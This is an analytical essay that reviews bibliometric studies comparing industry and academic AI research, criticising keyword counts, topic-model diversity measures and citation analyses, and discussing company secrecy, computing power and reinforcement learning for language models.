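Suppose that 10% of industry papers and 10% of academic papers are about RL. Among the rest, 30% of industry papers and 20% of academic papers cite at least one work with "reinforcement" in its title. The table shows the result for 1,000 papers in each group.

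| Invented example | Industry | Academic |
|---|---|---|
| Papers about RL | 100 | 100 |
| Other papers that cite an RL title | 270 | 180 |
| Papers that match the search | 370 | 280 |
| Mention share | 37% | 28% |

The industry share is nine points higher even though both groups do the same amount of RL research. Nine points is most of the gap that Hagendorff and Meding found.

Company researchers might cite more papers with "reinforcement learning" in the title for reasons as trivial as who their colleagues are. DeepMind's best-known early paper, about a program that learned to play Atari games, is called *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. If people at Google cited their colleagues' work slightly more often than other people did, the industry share would rise.

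Passing citations can also hide a real difference. If 20% of industry papers and 10% of academic papers were about RL, and 10% of the other industry papers and 20% of the other academic papers cited it in passing, both groups would have a mention share of 28%. Someone could check how much this matters by reading a random hundred matching papers from each group and recording how many are about the method. Hagendorff and Meding do not report such a check.

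### Words with several meanings

The word "adversarial" appears in papers on attacks, on generative adversarial networks (GANs), and on learning theory problems in which an imagined opponent chooses the data. Counting these papers together can mislead readers about attacks, the topic that matters most for safety. For example, suppose 30% of industry papers concern GANs and 5% concern attacks, while the academic figures are 15% and 10%. Leaving learning theory aside, if no paper covers both topics, industry leads on "adversarial" by 35% to 25%, although academia devotes twice as large a share of its papers to attacks.

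Hagendorff and Meding were more careful about ambiguity in their separate search for words related to social impact. They searched for "anonymity" rather than "anonym", because many authors thank their anonymous reviewers, and for "AI safety" rather than "safety". They could have treated "adversarial" similarly by counting "generative adversarial" and "adversarial example" separately.

The problem is worse for the general vocabulary of safety. In *Who Cares About Trust?*, a 2023 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Toney and Probasco searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms from a risk management framework by the US standards agency NIST. They found 322,209 papers, 14% of all the AI papers in CSET's database. They then looked at where these papers fell among CSET's roughly 166,000 research clusters, which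 are groups of papers from all of science linked by citations.

The word "reliability" appeared in AI papers in 15,103 clusters, "safety" in 9,120, "robustness" in 8,758 and "fairness" in only 958. Common words reach more clusters partly because a single paper is enough for a cluster to count. But the common words were rarely the main vocabulary of a research area. Only 18 clusters had one of the 13 terms in at least a quarter of their papers. "Robustness" was the most frequent term in three of those clusters, and "safety" and "reliability" in one each.

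Restricting a search to titles and abstracts doesn't ensure that the papers it finds use a word in the intended sense. In earlier work, CSET found that many papers with "safety" or "security" in the title or abstract were about using AI to deal with some other danger, for example by checking whether cyclists wear helmets or detecting face masks. In a count of these papers, a company that sold such systems could appear to be a leader in AI safety.

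Keyword searches also miss relevant papers. Toney and Probasco examined a large cluster on adversarial attacks, where the share of papers using any of the 13 terms rose from 25% to 57% between about 2017 and 2021. Even at the end of that period, a keyword search would have missed 43% of the cluster. Researchers' vocabulary can also change faster than their subject. If the number of papers added to the cluster had been the same every year, a keyword count would still have more than doubled. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the 2013 paper on attacks, is among the most cited works in the clusters they studied, but "interpretable" is the only one of the 13 terms they list for it.

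### Words chosen with hindsight

Hagendorff and Meding searched for terms that were already well known when they began their study. This is a sensible way to find out who worked on those methods early. But because the search left out methods that failed, it can't show that companies are good at picking methods, or that a method succeeded because companies picked it.

If companies try every new method a year before universities do, they will have a one-year lead on the failures as well as the successes. Capsule networks, a design for image recognition that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google presented in 2017, would be a useful comparison because they attracted a great deal of attention and then largely faded. If industry papers also mentioned capsule networks a year before university papers did, their lead on "reinforcement" would look more like a general tendency to try new methods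 early.

People may also remember a method because a company made it famous. RL became widely known outside the field in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Anyone choosing the great successes of that period from memory would probably choose RL, and DeepMind was bound to have worked on it early. Hagendorff and Meding also checked the words "deep" and "convolution", but these do not solve the problem because they too stand for methods that succeeded.

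### Other sources of an industry lead

A single laboratory could account for much of the gap, because DeepMind specialized in RL and the industry group contains only 731 papers. If DeepMind wrote 100 of the 731, and 90% of its papers matched the search compared with 50% for industry overall, then removing DeepMind would lower industry's figure to about 44% and close more than half of the 11.2-point gap. If DeepMind wrote about 160 papers with the same match rate, removing them would close the entire gap.

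Hagendorff and Meding consider their results very robust, though they acknowledge that small data sets tend to produce extreme results. But their confidence interval treats papers from the same laboratory as independent, so it is probably too narrow. It also can't show whether other companies had the same interests, and they give no results with DeepMind left out. A single laboratory can make up a large share of such data. Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, cites an estimate by the AI search company Zeta Alpha that DeepMind alone accounted for 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022.

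Companies can also gain a lead by hiring people who already work on a rising topic. Suppose 200 of a field's 1,000 academic papers each year and 20 of its 100 industry papers are about reinforcement learning (RL), a 20% share for each group. If a company hires a university group that writes 20 RL papers a year, the academic share falls to 180 of 980, or 18%, and the industry share rises to 40 of 120, or 33%. This creates a 15-point gap even though nobody has changed topic and the field still publishes 220 RL papers a year.

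Ian Goodfellow's career shows how this happens. After the original GAN paper, he moved from the University of Montréal to Google and later to OpenAI. Papers he wrote at either company with colleagues from the same company would add to industry's share for "adversarial", although the interest in the subject began at a university. Hagendorff and Meding raise the same problem about citations. They accept that industry papers may be cited more because companies hire successful academics, and that they can't separate this from any effect of working at a company. The problem applies equally to their word count, though they don't mention it there.

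Finally, industry may have done more deep learning. Both "adversarial" and "reinforcement" were more common in papers on neural networks than in, for example, papers on statistical theory. If 60% of deep learning papers and 20% of other papers contain one of the words, and deep learning makes up 70% of industry papers but 45% of academic ones, then 48% of industry papers and 38% of academic papers contain the word. This gap arises even though companies in the example have no special interest in either method.

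The similar trends for "deep" and "convolution" make this explanation more plausible, because an industry lead in deep learning as a whole would produce them. An early move into deep learning would arguably be more important than a lead on RL, but it would not show that companies had a particular interest in adversarial attacks or any other subject related to safety. A simple first test would be to compare only papers that mention "convolution". If industry's lead disappeared within that group, the general explanation would be better.

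### Research that companies keep to themselves

The problems so far concern papers that companies published. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for staff to publish. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the laboratory now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Both accounts rely on the *Financial Times* report, which drew on interviews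 with seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

Other companies had become more secretive too. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that after the release of ChatGPT, leading AI companies began asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing. For years, these companies had recruited academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing.

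A six-month delay is large compared with the leads that word counts are meant to measure. If a company is twelve months ahead of universities on a topic and waits six months before publishing, its papers will be only six months ahead. The effect can be larger at an annual conference, because a paper that misses one deadline has to wait a year for the next. Word counts from 2025 papers could therefore make industry's lead seem to have shrunk when only its publication rules had changed.

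Selective withholding also distorts comparisons between topics. If a company withholds mainly its work on generative AI, its other topics will take up a larger share of its published papers than of its research. Papers about how models fail are especially likely to be withheld if they would embarrass the company, and some of these papers matter for safety. A low number of company papers on model failures could therefore mean that companies do little of this research or that they publish little of it.

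Some research becomes public years later and in another form. 央广网's *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (2026), an article on China National Radio's website, describes how OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released some of the company's internal pretraining measurements for the first time on November 22, 2026. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, and the measurements track how well successive models do this. They include a figure for GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022. A count of conference papers would have missed this work while it was secret and would still miss it now, because Pachocki published it as an article. Many comparable details remain private. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems.

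Company secrecy can also affect papers without a company author. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes an October 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish about their models, out of concern for trade secrets. If an evaluator left out a finding for this reason, the work missing from the count would be non-company work.

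Companies are publishing more papers overall, even though the leading laboratories have become more secretive. The Prompt Index's *The ChatGPT Effect on AI Research Networks* summarizes a count of preprints in the AI section of arXiv, the main preprint server for the field. Papers from industry alone rose from 729 in 2021 to 2,594 in 2025, while their share of all papers stayed just under 6%. These totals combine the leading laboratories with many smaller companies, so OpenAI or Google DeepMind could be publishing much less than before. The totals are also rough, because affiliations could not be established for 16,462 of the 2025 papers, more than six times the number attributed to industry.

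### A better design

Researchers would do better to search only titles and abstracts, which removes most passing citations. In the RL example above, the shares of 37% and 28% would both fall to about 10%, as long as papers about RL mention it in their abstracts. To handle ambiguous words and missing keywords, researchers would then need a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to identify a paper's topic.

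ETO, CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, built a classifier of this kind for AI safety.

1. It wrote a definition of AI safety research. The main subject of a paper has to fit the definition, so a short impact assessment in an unrelated paper isn't enough. The definition also normally excludes the use of AI against dangers in other fields, which would rule out the papers on bicycle helmets.
2. CSET staff labelled papers by hand and revised the definition over several rounds.
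3. ETO wrote simple labelling rules, many of them based on keywords, and tested them on some of the hand-labelled papers. It kept a rule only if at least 74% of the papers that the rule marked as safety research really were.
4. It used the rules together to label a much larger set, trained the classifier on those labels and tested it on papers it had set aside.

The classifier might work better on industry papers than on academic ones, or the reverse, which would distort a comparison between companies and universities. If 10% of the papers in each group are about a topic, but the classifier finds 90% of those from industry and 70% of those from universities, the measured shares will be 9% and 7%. To check for this, the researchers would have to label a sample from each group by hand and report the classifier's errors separately for each.

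Researchers could avoid hindsight bias by choosing which words to count using only information from the start of the period. For instance, they could track every technical phrase that first appeared in more than 1% of papers in 2016, including those that later faded. If industry was as early to use the phrases that faded as the ones that caught on, its lead on the latter would be weak evidence of its influence. Repeating each comparison with one large laboratory removed at a time would show whether the result depended on any single laboratory, such as DeepMind or Google.

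The researchers should also track authors as they change employers. For each early industry paper on reinforcement learning (RL), they would check whether its authors had already published on RL at a university. If most had, companies mainly entered the field by hiring people who already worked in it. If most authors took up RL only after joining a company, hiring would be a poor explanation for the early industry papers.

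Tracking authors over time requires identifying them more carefully than the original study did. Hagendorff and Meding treated everyone with the same name as one person, which reduced 41,939 author entries to 18,060 people. They considered the resulting errors negligible, which may have been true for their purposes. But in a study of careers, a professor and a company engineer with the same name would look like one researcher who had changed jobs.

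## Which topics companies favour and whether their range is narrower

Unlike counting words, a topic model doesn't require anyone to choose the words in advance, and if it uses only abstracts, it can't misclassify a face recognition paper as reinforcement learning (RL) because of a passing citation. Klinger and colleagues fitted a topic model to AI papers on arXiv in a study they released in 2020 and revised in 2022. Relative to their output, companies published more than other institutions on RL and adversarial attacks, and less on health, law and ethics. The researchers also concluded that company research covers a narrower range of topics. This is well supported for company papers taken together, but the evidence that a typical company covers a narrower range than a university of the same size is weak.

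### Sorting papers into topics

The researchers downloaded the 1.84 million articles that arXiv held in August 2020. They took about 89,000 AI papers from four of the subject categories that authors choose when posting. To find AI research in other categories, they listed words that were unusually common in those four, added words that appear in similar contexts, and included any other paper whose abstract contained enough words from the list.

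Their topic model, topSBM, links words that appear in the same abstracts and divides the resulting network into groups of closely linked words, which become the topics. One topic includes "reinforcement learning" and "q learning", and another includes "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare". With most topic models, the researcher has to set the number of topics, but topSBM determines it by searching for the division that describes the data most compactly. It produced 750 topics.

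The researchers dropped 193 of the topics. Some had only one or two words, and others appeared in more than 10% of papers and mostly contained stock academic vocabulary such as "previously reported". Stock phrases can distort measures of diversity. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), topic diversity in the health and life sciences seemed to fall sharply after 2022, but removing 105 such phrases made the trend much flatter. However, the 10% limit would also remove a genuine topic that more than a tenth of papers shared, such as deep neural networks in general, which would hide some of the concentration the study set out to measure.

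### Four measures of diversity

A body of research is more diverse if it covers more topics, covers them more evenly, or covers topics that differ more from each other. Klinger and colleagues used several measures because each weights these qualities differently. In the formulas, pᵢ is the share of topic i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is larger if the two rarely appear in the same papers.

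- Concentration is C = Σ pᵢ². If each paper has one topic, this is the chance that two papers drawn at random have the same one. A higher value means less diversity.
- Shannon entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is zero if one topic accounts for everything and highest if all topics have equal shares.
- Rao–Stirling diversity is R = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ, summed over all i and j. This is the average distance between two papers drawn at random.
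- Weitzman diversity ignores the shares. It joins the two closest topics, then the next closest topics or groups, and so on until only one group is left. The measure is the sum of the distances at which they joined.

Suppose two laboratories both work on image recognition, video tracking, and law and ethics. Image recognition and video tracking are close together, at a distance of 0.2, and law and ethics is 0.8 away from both. The first laboratory publishes 50% of its papers on image recognition, 30% on video tracking and 20% on law and ethics. The second publishes 80% on image recognition and 10% on each of the other two.

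| Measure | Shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 | 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| Rao–Stirling | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Weitzman | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 |

The second laboratory is less diverse on every measure except Weitzman, which scores the two equally because they work on the same three topics. If the first laboratory swapped the shares of video tracking and law, its concentration and entropy would stay the same, but its Rao–Stirling score would rise to 0.38 because more of its work would be far from image recognition. If the second laboratory gave up law and ethics, its Weitzman score would fall from 1.0 to 0.2, although the topic made up only a tenth of its papers. Weitzman diversity is therefore best for checking whether a laboratory works on unusual topics at all, and the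 other measures are better for showing where most of its effort goes.

### Whether the whole field has narrowed

Klinger and colleagues measured the diversity of AI research using three versions each of balance (concentration or entropy), Rao–Stirling and Weitzman metrics. On the balance and Rao–Stirling metrics, diversity increased greatly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The Weitzman metrics mostly rose earlier, then levelled off. One of them dropped in 2020, but the data for that year covered only about eight months.

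The results were broadly similar when the researchers selected papers by citations, used an older type of topic model, or drew 1,000 papers from each year so that recent years would not dominate. In some of these checks, diversity declined slightly at the end of the period. Overall, *A narrowing of AI research?* provides better evidence that diversity stopped growing than that it fell.

A newer study found that research at AI conferences and journals became more concentrated from 2012 to 2017, the years in which Klinger and colleagues found rising diversity. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 papers published at these venues between 1990 and 2021 into 150 topics. They measured inequality between the topics with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all topics are the same size and approaches 1 if a single topic has nearly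 all the papers. Inequality fell until about 2012 and then rose.

The difference may come from arXiv. Only 6% of the AI papers that Klinger and colleagues analysed date from before 2013. As more research communities began posting there, the range of topics on the server could have grown even if the field's range did not. Established conferences and journals probably give a better picture of the field over that period. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rise in inequality reflects the growing dominance of deep learning. They did not separate company papers from university papers, so their result can't show whether companies contributed to the rise.

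Recent conference papers suggest that the concentration has continued. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* counts papers with a language-model keyword at five conferences. There were fewer than 340 a year through 2022 and 3,720 in 2025, about 19% of all papers accepted that year. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* measures the distance between papers' vocabularies and finds no change in physics or mathematics, but describes computer science as converging on deep learning and generative AI.

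Papers that share a method can still study different problems, though. In 2018 a paper on translation and one on legal documents might have listed different techniques as keywords, while today both might list "large language models". A topic count would show this as narrowing even if researchers were still working on as many problems as before.

Concentration on one method could still be a problem because, as Klinger and colleagues argue, a field with few alternatives will find it hard to switch if its dominant method turns out to have a serious flaw. They point out that backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, was of little practical use for decades before deep learning took off. But they accept that some diversity may be unhelpful, for example if academics keep using older methods because they lack the skills or hardware for newer ones.

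### Comparing companies with other institutions

Klinger and colleagues compared the sectors by drawing random samples of 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, all from after 2015. Equal sample sizes matter because a larger collection usually contains more topics. They repeated the draw 30 times for each version of each diversity measure, and the company samples were less diverse on average in all nine versions.

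This is good evidence about the two sets of papers, but it doesn't show that individual companies work on a narrow range of topics. A few large companies write much of the company research. The 15 most active took part in roughly a quarter of all AI papers on arXiv between 2015 and 2019, while the papers without a company author came from institutions all over the world. If every organisation worked on three topics out of 200, a thousand papers from 15 companies could cover at most 45 topics, while the same number from 300 universities could cover most of the 200. The company papers would cover fewer topics even though each company worked on as many as each university.

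The researchers also compared individual organisations. They took 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers and measured the diversity of each in 2018, 2019 and 2020, which gave 564 observations. They then fitted this model:

diversity = a + b₁ × company + b₂ × log(papers) + b₃ × year

The company term is 1 for companies and 0 for other organisations. A negative b₁ would mean that companies' research is less diverse than that of other organisations that publish the same number of papers in the same year. The table shows the estimates of b₁ with their t-values in brackets. A t-value is the estimate divided by its standard error. By convention, an estimate is significant at the 5% level if its t-value is beyond about ±1.96, or at the looser 10% level if it is beyond about ±1.65.

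| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | −0.07 (−0.99) | −0.13 (−1.79) | −0.08 (−1.67) |
| Weitzman | +0.04 (0.69) | −0.01 (−0.15) | −0.10 (−4.41) |
| Rao–Stirling | −0.09 (−1.28) | −0.02 (−0.32) | −0.31 (−3.66) |

Eight of the nine estimates are negative, but only two are significant at the 5% level and two more at the 10% level. The published table nevertheless gives every estimate at least one star, which according to the caption means a p-value below 0.1. One of the starred estimates has a t-value of −0.15, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.88. The table also stars estimates of the year effect with t-values close to zero, so the stars are probably a formatting error.

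Even the two strongest results may be less certain than they look. Each organisation appears three times, and its diversity in one year probably resembles its diversity in the next. Unless the standard errors allow for this, they will be too small and the t-values too large.

### Why the fixed effects don't help

Klinger and colleagues then added organisation fixed effects (a separate constant for each organisation) and report that the company effect became stronger and more significant. In the third Rao–Stirling version, for example, it went from −0.31 to −0.72.

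These estimates have no clear meaning, because no organisation became or stopped being a company during the three years. Google was a company in 2018, 2019 and 2020, so its own constant already includes any effect of being one. Changing b₁ from −0.72 to zero and subtracting 0.72 from every company's constant would leave the model's predictions exactly the same. The data therefore can't determine b₁, and the published figure depends on how the software selected one of the values that fit equally well. The nine estimates with fixed effects should not count as evidence about companies.

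The researchers used the constants from the same Rao–Stirling version to rank organisations by diversity. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Stanford, Google and Microsoft were among the narrowest. The problem with the company label doesn't affect comparisons between universities, since the label is zero for all of them. But these universities are among the largest publishers, so their ranks depend on how much diversity the model predicts for a large publisher.

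Adding the fixed effects raised b₂, the coefficient on the number of papers, from 0.99 to 1.37. If the researchers used natural logarithms, the predicted score for an organisation with ten times as many papers is then 3.2 units higher, rather than 2.3. That 0.9-unit difference is nearly three times the size of the company effect (−0.31). A large university could therefore appear narrow mainly because its predicted score was too high. Klinger and colleagues also advise caution because most of the constants have very wide confidence intervals. Elite American universities, which collaborate closely with companies, could plausibly have a narrow range, but this ranking doesn't establish that they do.

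*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites the study as part of the evidence that AI research, especially when companies are involved, increasingly focuses on a limited number of tasks and methods. That conclusion is stronger than the samples support. They show that company papers were less diverse than others after 2015, but not that the diversity of company papers was falling. In the regressions without fixed effects, seven of the nine estimated year effects are positive, which would mean that organisations were broadening their research, but none of the nine is clearly different from zero.

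### What each sector works on

The differences in topics are easier to interpret than the differences in diversity. Klinger and colleagues compared each topic's share of the papers with a company author with its share of all other papers. These are the examples they chose to highlight.

| Over-represented in papers with a company author | Over-represented in other papers |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Law and ethics |
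| Adversarial examples and attacks | Security of connected devices |
| Recommender systems | Patients and healthcare |
| Online advertising | Medical imaging |
| Running models on graphics processors | Infections and pandemics |
| Recurrent neural networks | Swarm optimisation |
| Source code and GitHub | Autonomous driving |

Companies put relatively more effort into language, computer vision, information retrieval and large-scale computing. They put relatively less into symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic, and into statistical methods outside deep learning. Färber and Tampakis, who also used Microsoft's publication database, similarly found that company papers were concentrated in vision and language.

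Many of the company topics have an obvious commercial use. Recommender systems and advertising bring in revenue, and companies need graphics processors to train large models. Autonomous driving is an exception, because academics worked on it more even though many companies were trying to build self-driving cars. Companies may have kept more of that work private, or the subject may have been very popular in university robotics groups. Academics lead on infections partly because the data run to August 2020 and include early research on Covid-19.

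The results for RL and adversarial attacks support the 11-point gap in the two-word count. They come from abstracts rather than full papers, so reference lists can't explain them. The main phrases in the company-favoured topic include "adversarial examples", "adversarial attacks" and "adversarial perturbations", which refer to attacks on models, so companies' lead on "adversarial" probably did not come only from generative adversarial networks (GANs).

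Because the company group includes mixed papers, the real differences between the sectors may be larger than the study shows.

The support has limits. Klinger and colleagues did not compare when each sector took up a topic, so their results are not evidence for or against a one-year or two-year lead. They also did not test whether the differences in individual topics could be due to chance. Their study shares many papers with Hagendorff and Meding's, because authors post most NeurIPS papers on arXiv. Neither study reports results without DeepMind.

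### Language models and computing power

Large language models have changed what both industry and academia study. In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) compared preprints from 2023 with those from 2018 to 2022, about 17,000 in all. Companies wrote a smaller share in 2023, largely because Google and other big technology companies published less. Even so, the number of language-model papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category, which covers research on social effects, grew twentyfold over the same period.

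Movva and colleagues also found that mixed papers tended to cover the topics companies focused on. But Yamauchi and Katsurai found no significant difference in content between mixed papers and other papers at AAAI and IJCAI. Their data cover all of AI from 2010 to 2023, so a pattern specific to language models could easily have been too small to notice.

Access to computing power is one likely reason companies and academics favour different topics. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) searched the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications on 25 machine learning topics from 2012 to 2021 for words related to large-scale computing, such as "GPU" and "distributed computing". A 10% increase in these words was associated with a 1.73% decrease in the share of a topic's papers written by academic teams alone. For language modelling, the decrease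 was 2.76%.

Part of this relationship may come from the choice of words. The list also includes "GPT", "Megatron", "Gshard" and "175B", which are names and sizes of models that companies built. A topic could score high because its papers discuss company models, even if the research needs little computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues took the words from abstracts that presented models with large training runs, and report that other reasonable lists give the same general result.

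The evidence of a difference in resources is more direct. In a sample of NeurIPS papers from 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. Some industry teams had no better hardware than academic teams, but about 30% had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that came out in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and academic institutions alone produced one.

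Training a model of that size creates problems that smaller projects rarely meet. The model may be too big for one processor, so engineers have to divide it among hundreds, and a training run that becomes unstable after several weeks wastes a lot of money. Besiroglu and colleagues found that leading language-processing papers from companies often dealt with dividing training among processors, saving memory and keeping training stable, while leading academic papers mostly did not. They call the difference stark but give no figures.

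*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes academic institutions as focusing on efficiency, robustness and theory, and companies as leaning toward applications and deployment. This seems to conflict with companies' lead on adversarial attacks, a central part of robustness research, and with their interest in saving memory. The study illustrates the contrast with word clouds for one company, Google, and one university, Tsinghua, which is weak evidence about two whole sectors. The two sectors may also mean different things by "efficiency". An academic group may want a model to run on a single processor, while a company may want to cut the cost of a training run that uses thousands.

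*Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) compares software engineering conference papers based on large language models with other papers from the same period. Companies alone wrote a larger share of the language-model papers than of the others, both in the research track and in the separate track for software engineering in practice. In the research track, companies alone wrote 1.9% of the language-model papers and 0.2% of the others, while academic institutions alone wrote 63.4% and 70.9%. In the practice track, companies alone wrote 29.8% of the language-model papers and 19.1% of the others.

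Companies were thus over-represented in language-model research in both tracks, but the difference was fairly small in the research track, where most language-model papers had no company author. Software engineering researchers can often use an existing model without training one, so universities may find it easier to keep up in this field than in core machine learning.

### What replaced GANs and game-playing

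GANs and game-playing programs are less central to AI research than they were in 2019. In image generation, attention has moved to diffusion models, which produce a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* counts about 128 papers on them in 2022 and 2,101 in 2025, more than a tenth of all papers at the five conferences. The count doesn't separate papers by affiliation, so it can't show whether companies favour diffusion models.

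RL's share of papers at the same five conferences rose only slightly between 2017 and 2025, from 5.6% to 6.1%. The number of RL papers grew from about 138 to 1,202, but the conferences grew almost as fast. A growing part of RL research now concerns training language models. In a typical setup, the model writes several answers to a mathematics problem and a program scores each one as right or wrong.

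The best recent data on this work come from Pan (2026), *From RL Papers to Framework Code*. Pan searched the titles and abstracts of 139,135 AI preprints from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,939 (5%) that mentioned both language models and RL. Of these, 1,598 proposed a general training method, meaning one not designed for a single task or application. The number of such papers rose from 72 in the first quarter of 2025 to 386 in the first quarter of 2026.

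Companies are heavily involved in research on reinforcement learning (RL) for language models. Pan took 31 methods from 2025 that at least one of seven widely used open-source training programs had adopted, and compared them with a random sample of 150 that none had. Of the adopted methods, 90% had an industry author, as did 64% of the random sample. Bosten and Kleinberg found a company author on a little over a third of natural language processing papers in 2024. That figure is only roughly comparable with the 64%, since one comes from preprints and the other from published papers, but the difference is large enough to suggest that companies favour RL for language models, as they did RL in the earlier data.

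The cost of training very large models explains only part of this. Of the adopted methods, 41% came from papers that trained a model with at least 30 billion parameters, compared with 10% of the other methods. But in the random sample, only 11 of the 90 papers that had an industry author and reported model size used a model that large. Companies' interest in the topic must therefore have other causes too, such as its direct use in their products.

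Reasoning and agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) may be the next topics to watch. At the five conferences, papers with the keyword "reasoning" rose from 47 in 2024 to 216 in 2025, and those on language-model agents rose from 12 to 51. Companies sell products built on both, but no count by affiliation yet shows whether they publish a disproportionate share of the research on these topics.

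## How company topics spread to universities

Companies publish relatively more than universities on reinforcement learning (RL) and adversarial attacks, and they may have taken up both a little earlier, but this doesn't show that universities followed them. Company topics could reach universities through citations, joint papers, funding, computing resources or hiring, and researchers have measured all of these. The measurements show that university researchers pay close attention to company work and depend on some company tools. But most of the measurements would look much the same if companies had sought out strong researchers on topics that were already rising.

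### Citations

Papers from companies receive more citations than other papers. Hagendorff and Meding fitted a negative binomial model, which suits counts that vary widely, to the citations of the conference papers they studied. The coefficient for industry compared with academia was 1.03. They write that this number has no direct interpretation, but such a model normally predicts the logarithm of the expected number of citations. On that scale, the expected number of citations for an industry paper is e^1.03, or about 2.8, times that for a comparable academic paper.

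Companies might receive more citations simply because they work on popular topics. Klinger and colleagues tested this on about 57,000 arXiv papers with a similar model:

log(expected citations) = a + b × company + c × team size + d × year + topic terms

The company term marks papers with a company author. For the topic terms, the researchers condensed each paper's mix of topics into up to 100 numbers. The table shows b with and without these terms.

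| Model | b | Citations relative to papers without a company author |
|---|---|---|
| Without topics | 0.898 | e^0.898 = 2.45 times |
| With topics | 0.761 | e^0.761 = 2.14 times |

Topic choice therefore explains only a small part of the advantage. Papers with a company author still receive about twice as many citations as others with a similar mix of topics (95% confidence interval: about 1.8 to 2.6 times). Some of the remaining gap could come from narrow, fast-growing topics that the 100 numbers describing each paper's topics are too coarse to capture.

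A citation also doesn't mean that a researcher took up the cited paper's topic. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* gives the example of the paper that introduced PyTorch, Meta's programming library for building neural networks. A university group that uses PyTorch to study crop diseases may cite that paper, even though Meta had no influence on the group's choice of topic.

In computer vision, Kotseruba and colleagues found similar topics in industry and academic papers, but a strong preference for citing industry papers. Their totals give averages of about 23 citations per industry paper, 12 per mixed paper and 10 per academic paper. The similar topics could mean that universities followed companies, that companies followed universities, or that neither influenced the other.

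Academic and industry papers also cite each other. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) examined language-processing papers from 2000 to 2022. Academic papers received more than half of the citations made by each type of paper (academic, industry and mixed), though industry's share has grown since 2013. Over the same period, academic and industry papers became more similar in the methods, datasets and tools they mention, especially after 2018.

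Zhao and colleagues link this convergence to the exchange of knowledge between the sectors. They found that papers that spread their citations more evenly across academic, industry and mixed papers were more similar to the other sector's work. The effect is small. Moving from the most concentrated citations to the most even raises the similarity score by about 0.02, compared with an average score of 0.72. The link is also only a correlation. Both sectors adopted the Transformer, a neural network design that researchers mostly at Google introduced in 2017, and this could have made both their papers more alike and their reference lists more mixed.

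### Following a phrase from one paper to another

Giziński and colleagues came closer to measuring the spread of topics, because they checked whether papers that cite a paper containing a phrase also use that phrase. They calculated a "sticking factor" for each phrase. If 200 papers cite at least one Big Tech paper with "graph neural network" in its abstract, and 60 of them use the phrase in their own abstracts, the phrase's sticking factor for Big Tech is 30%. They calculated the same figure for academic papers, for company papers in general and for mixed papers, using 166,455 papers in all.

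Across all phrases, sticking factors for academia, companies and Big Tech did not differ significantly. But when the researchers compared the same phrase across groups, it spread most from Big Tech papers and least from academic papers. This is some of the best evidence that ideas spread unusually well from company papers.

The evidence for Big Tech's lead may be weaker than it looks. Only about 0.5% of the papers came from Big Tech alone, so many phrases would have had very few papers citing a Big Tech source. The researchers also left out sticking factors of zero in at least their first comparison. Suppose a phrase has a 10% chance of spreading from any paper. If a thousand papers cite an academic source for it, the measured factor will be close to 10%. If only two cite a Big Tech source, the factor can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and leaving out the zeros guarantees a figure of at least 50%.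 If the researchers also left out zeros when they compared the same phrases, Big Tech's lead could partly result from its small number of papers.

A high sticking factor also doesn't show that anyone changed topic. People who already work on graph neural networks are the most likely to cite a well-known paper on them and to use the phrase themselves. To detect a change, researchers would need to look at what the citing authors had published before.

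A study of when topics first appear seems to suggest that they spread from universities to companies instead. *Detection, Analysis, and Prediction of Research Topics with Scientific Knowledge Graphs* (2021) traced the 5,000 most frequent topics in a catalogue of computer science and counted a topic as emerging once it had ten documents. Of these topics, 89.8% emerged first in academic papers, 7.2% in company patents and 3.0% in company papers. On average, topics emerged in academic papers 5.6 years earlier than in company papers.

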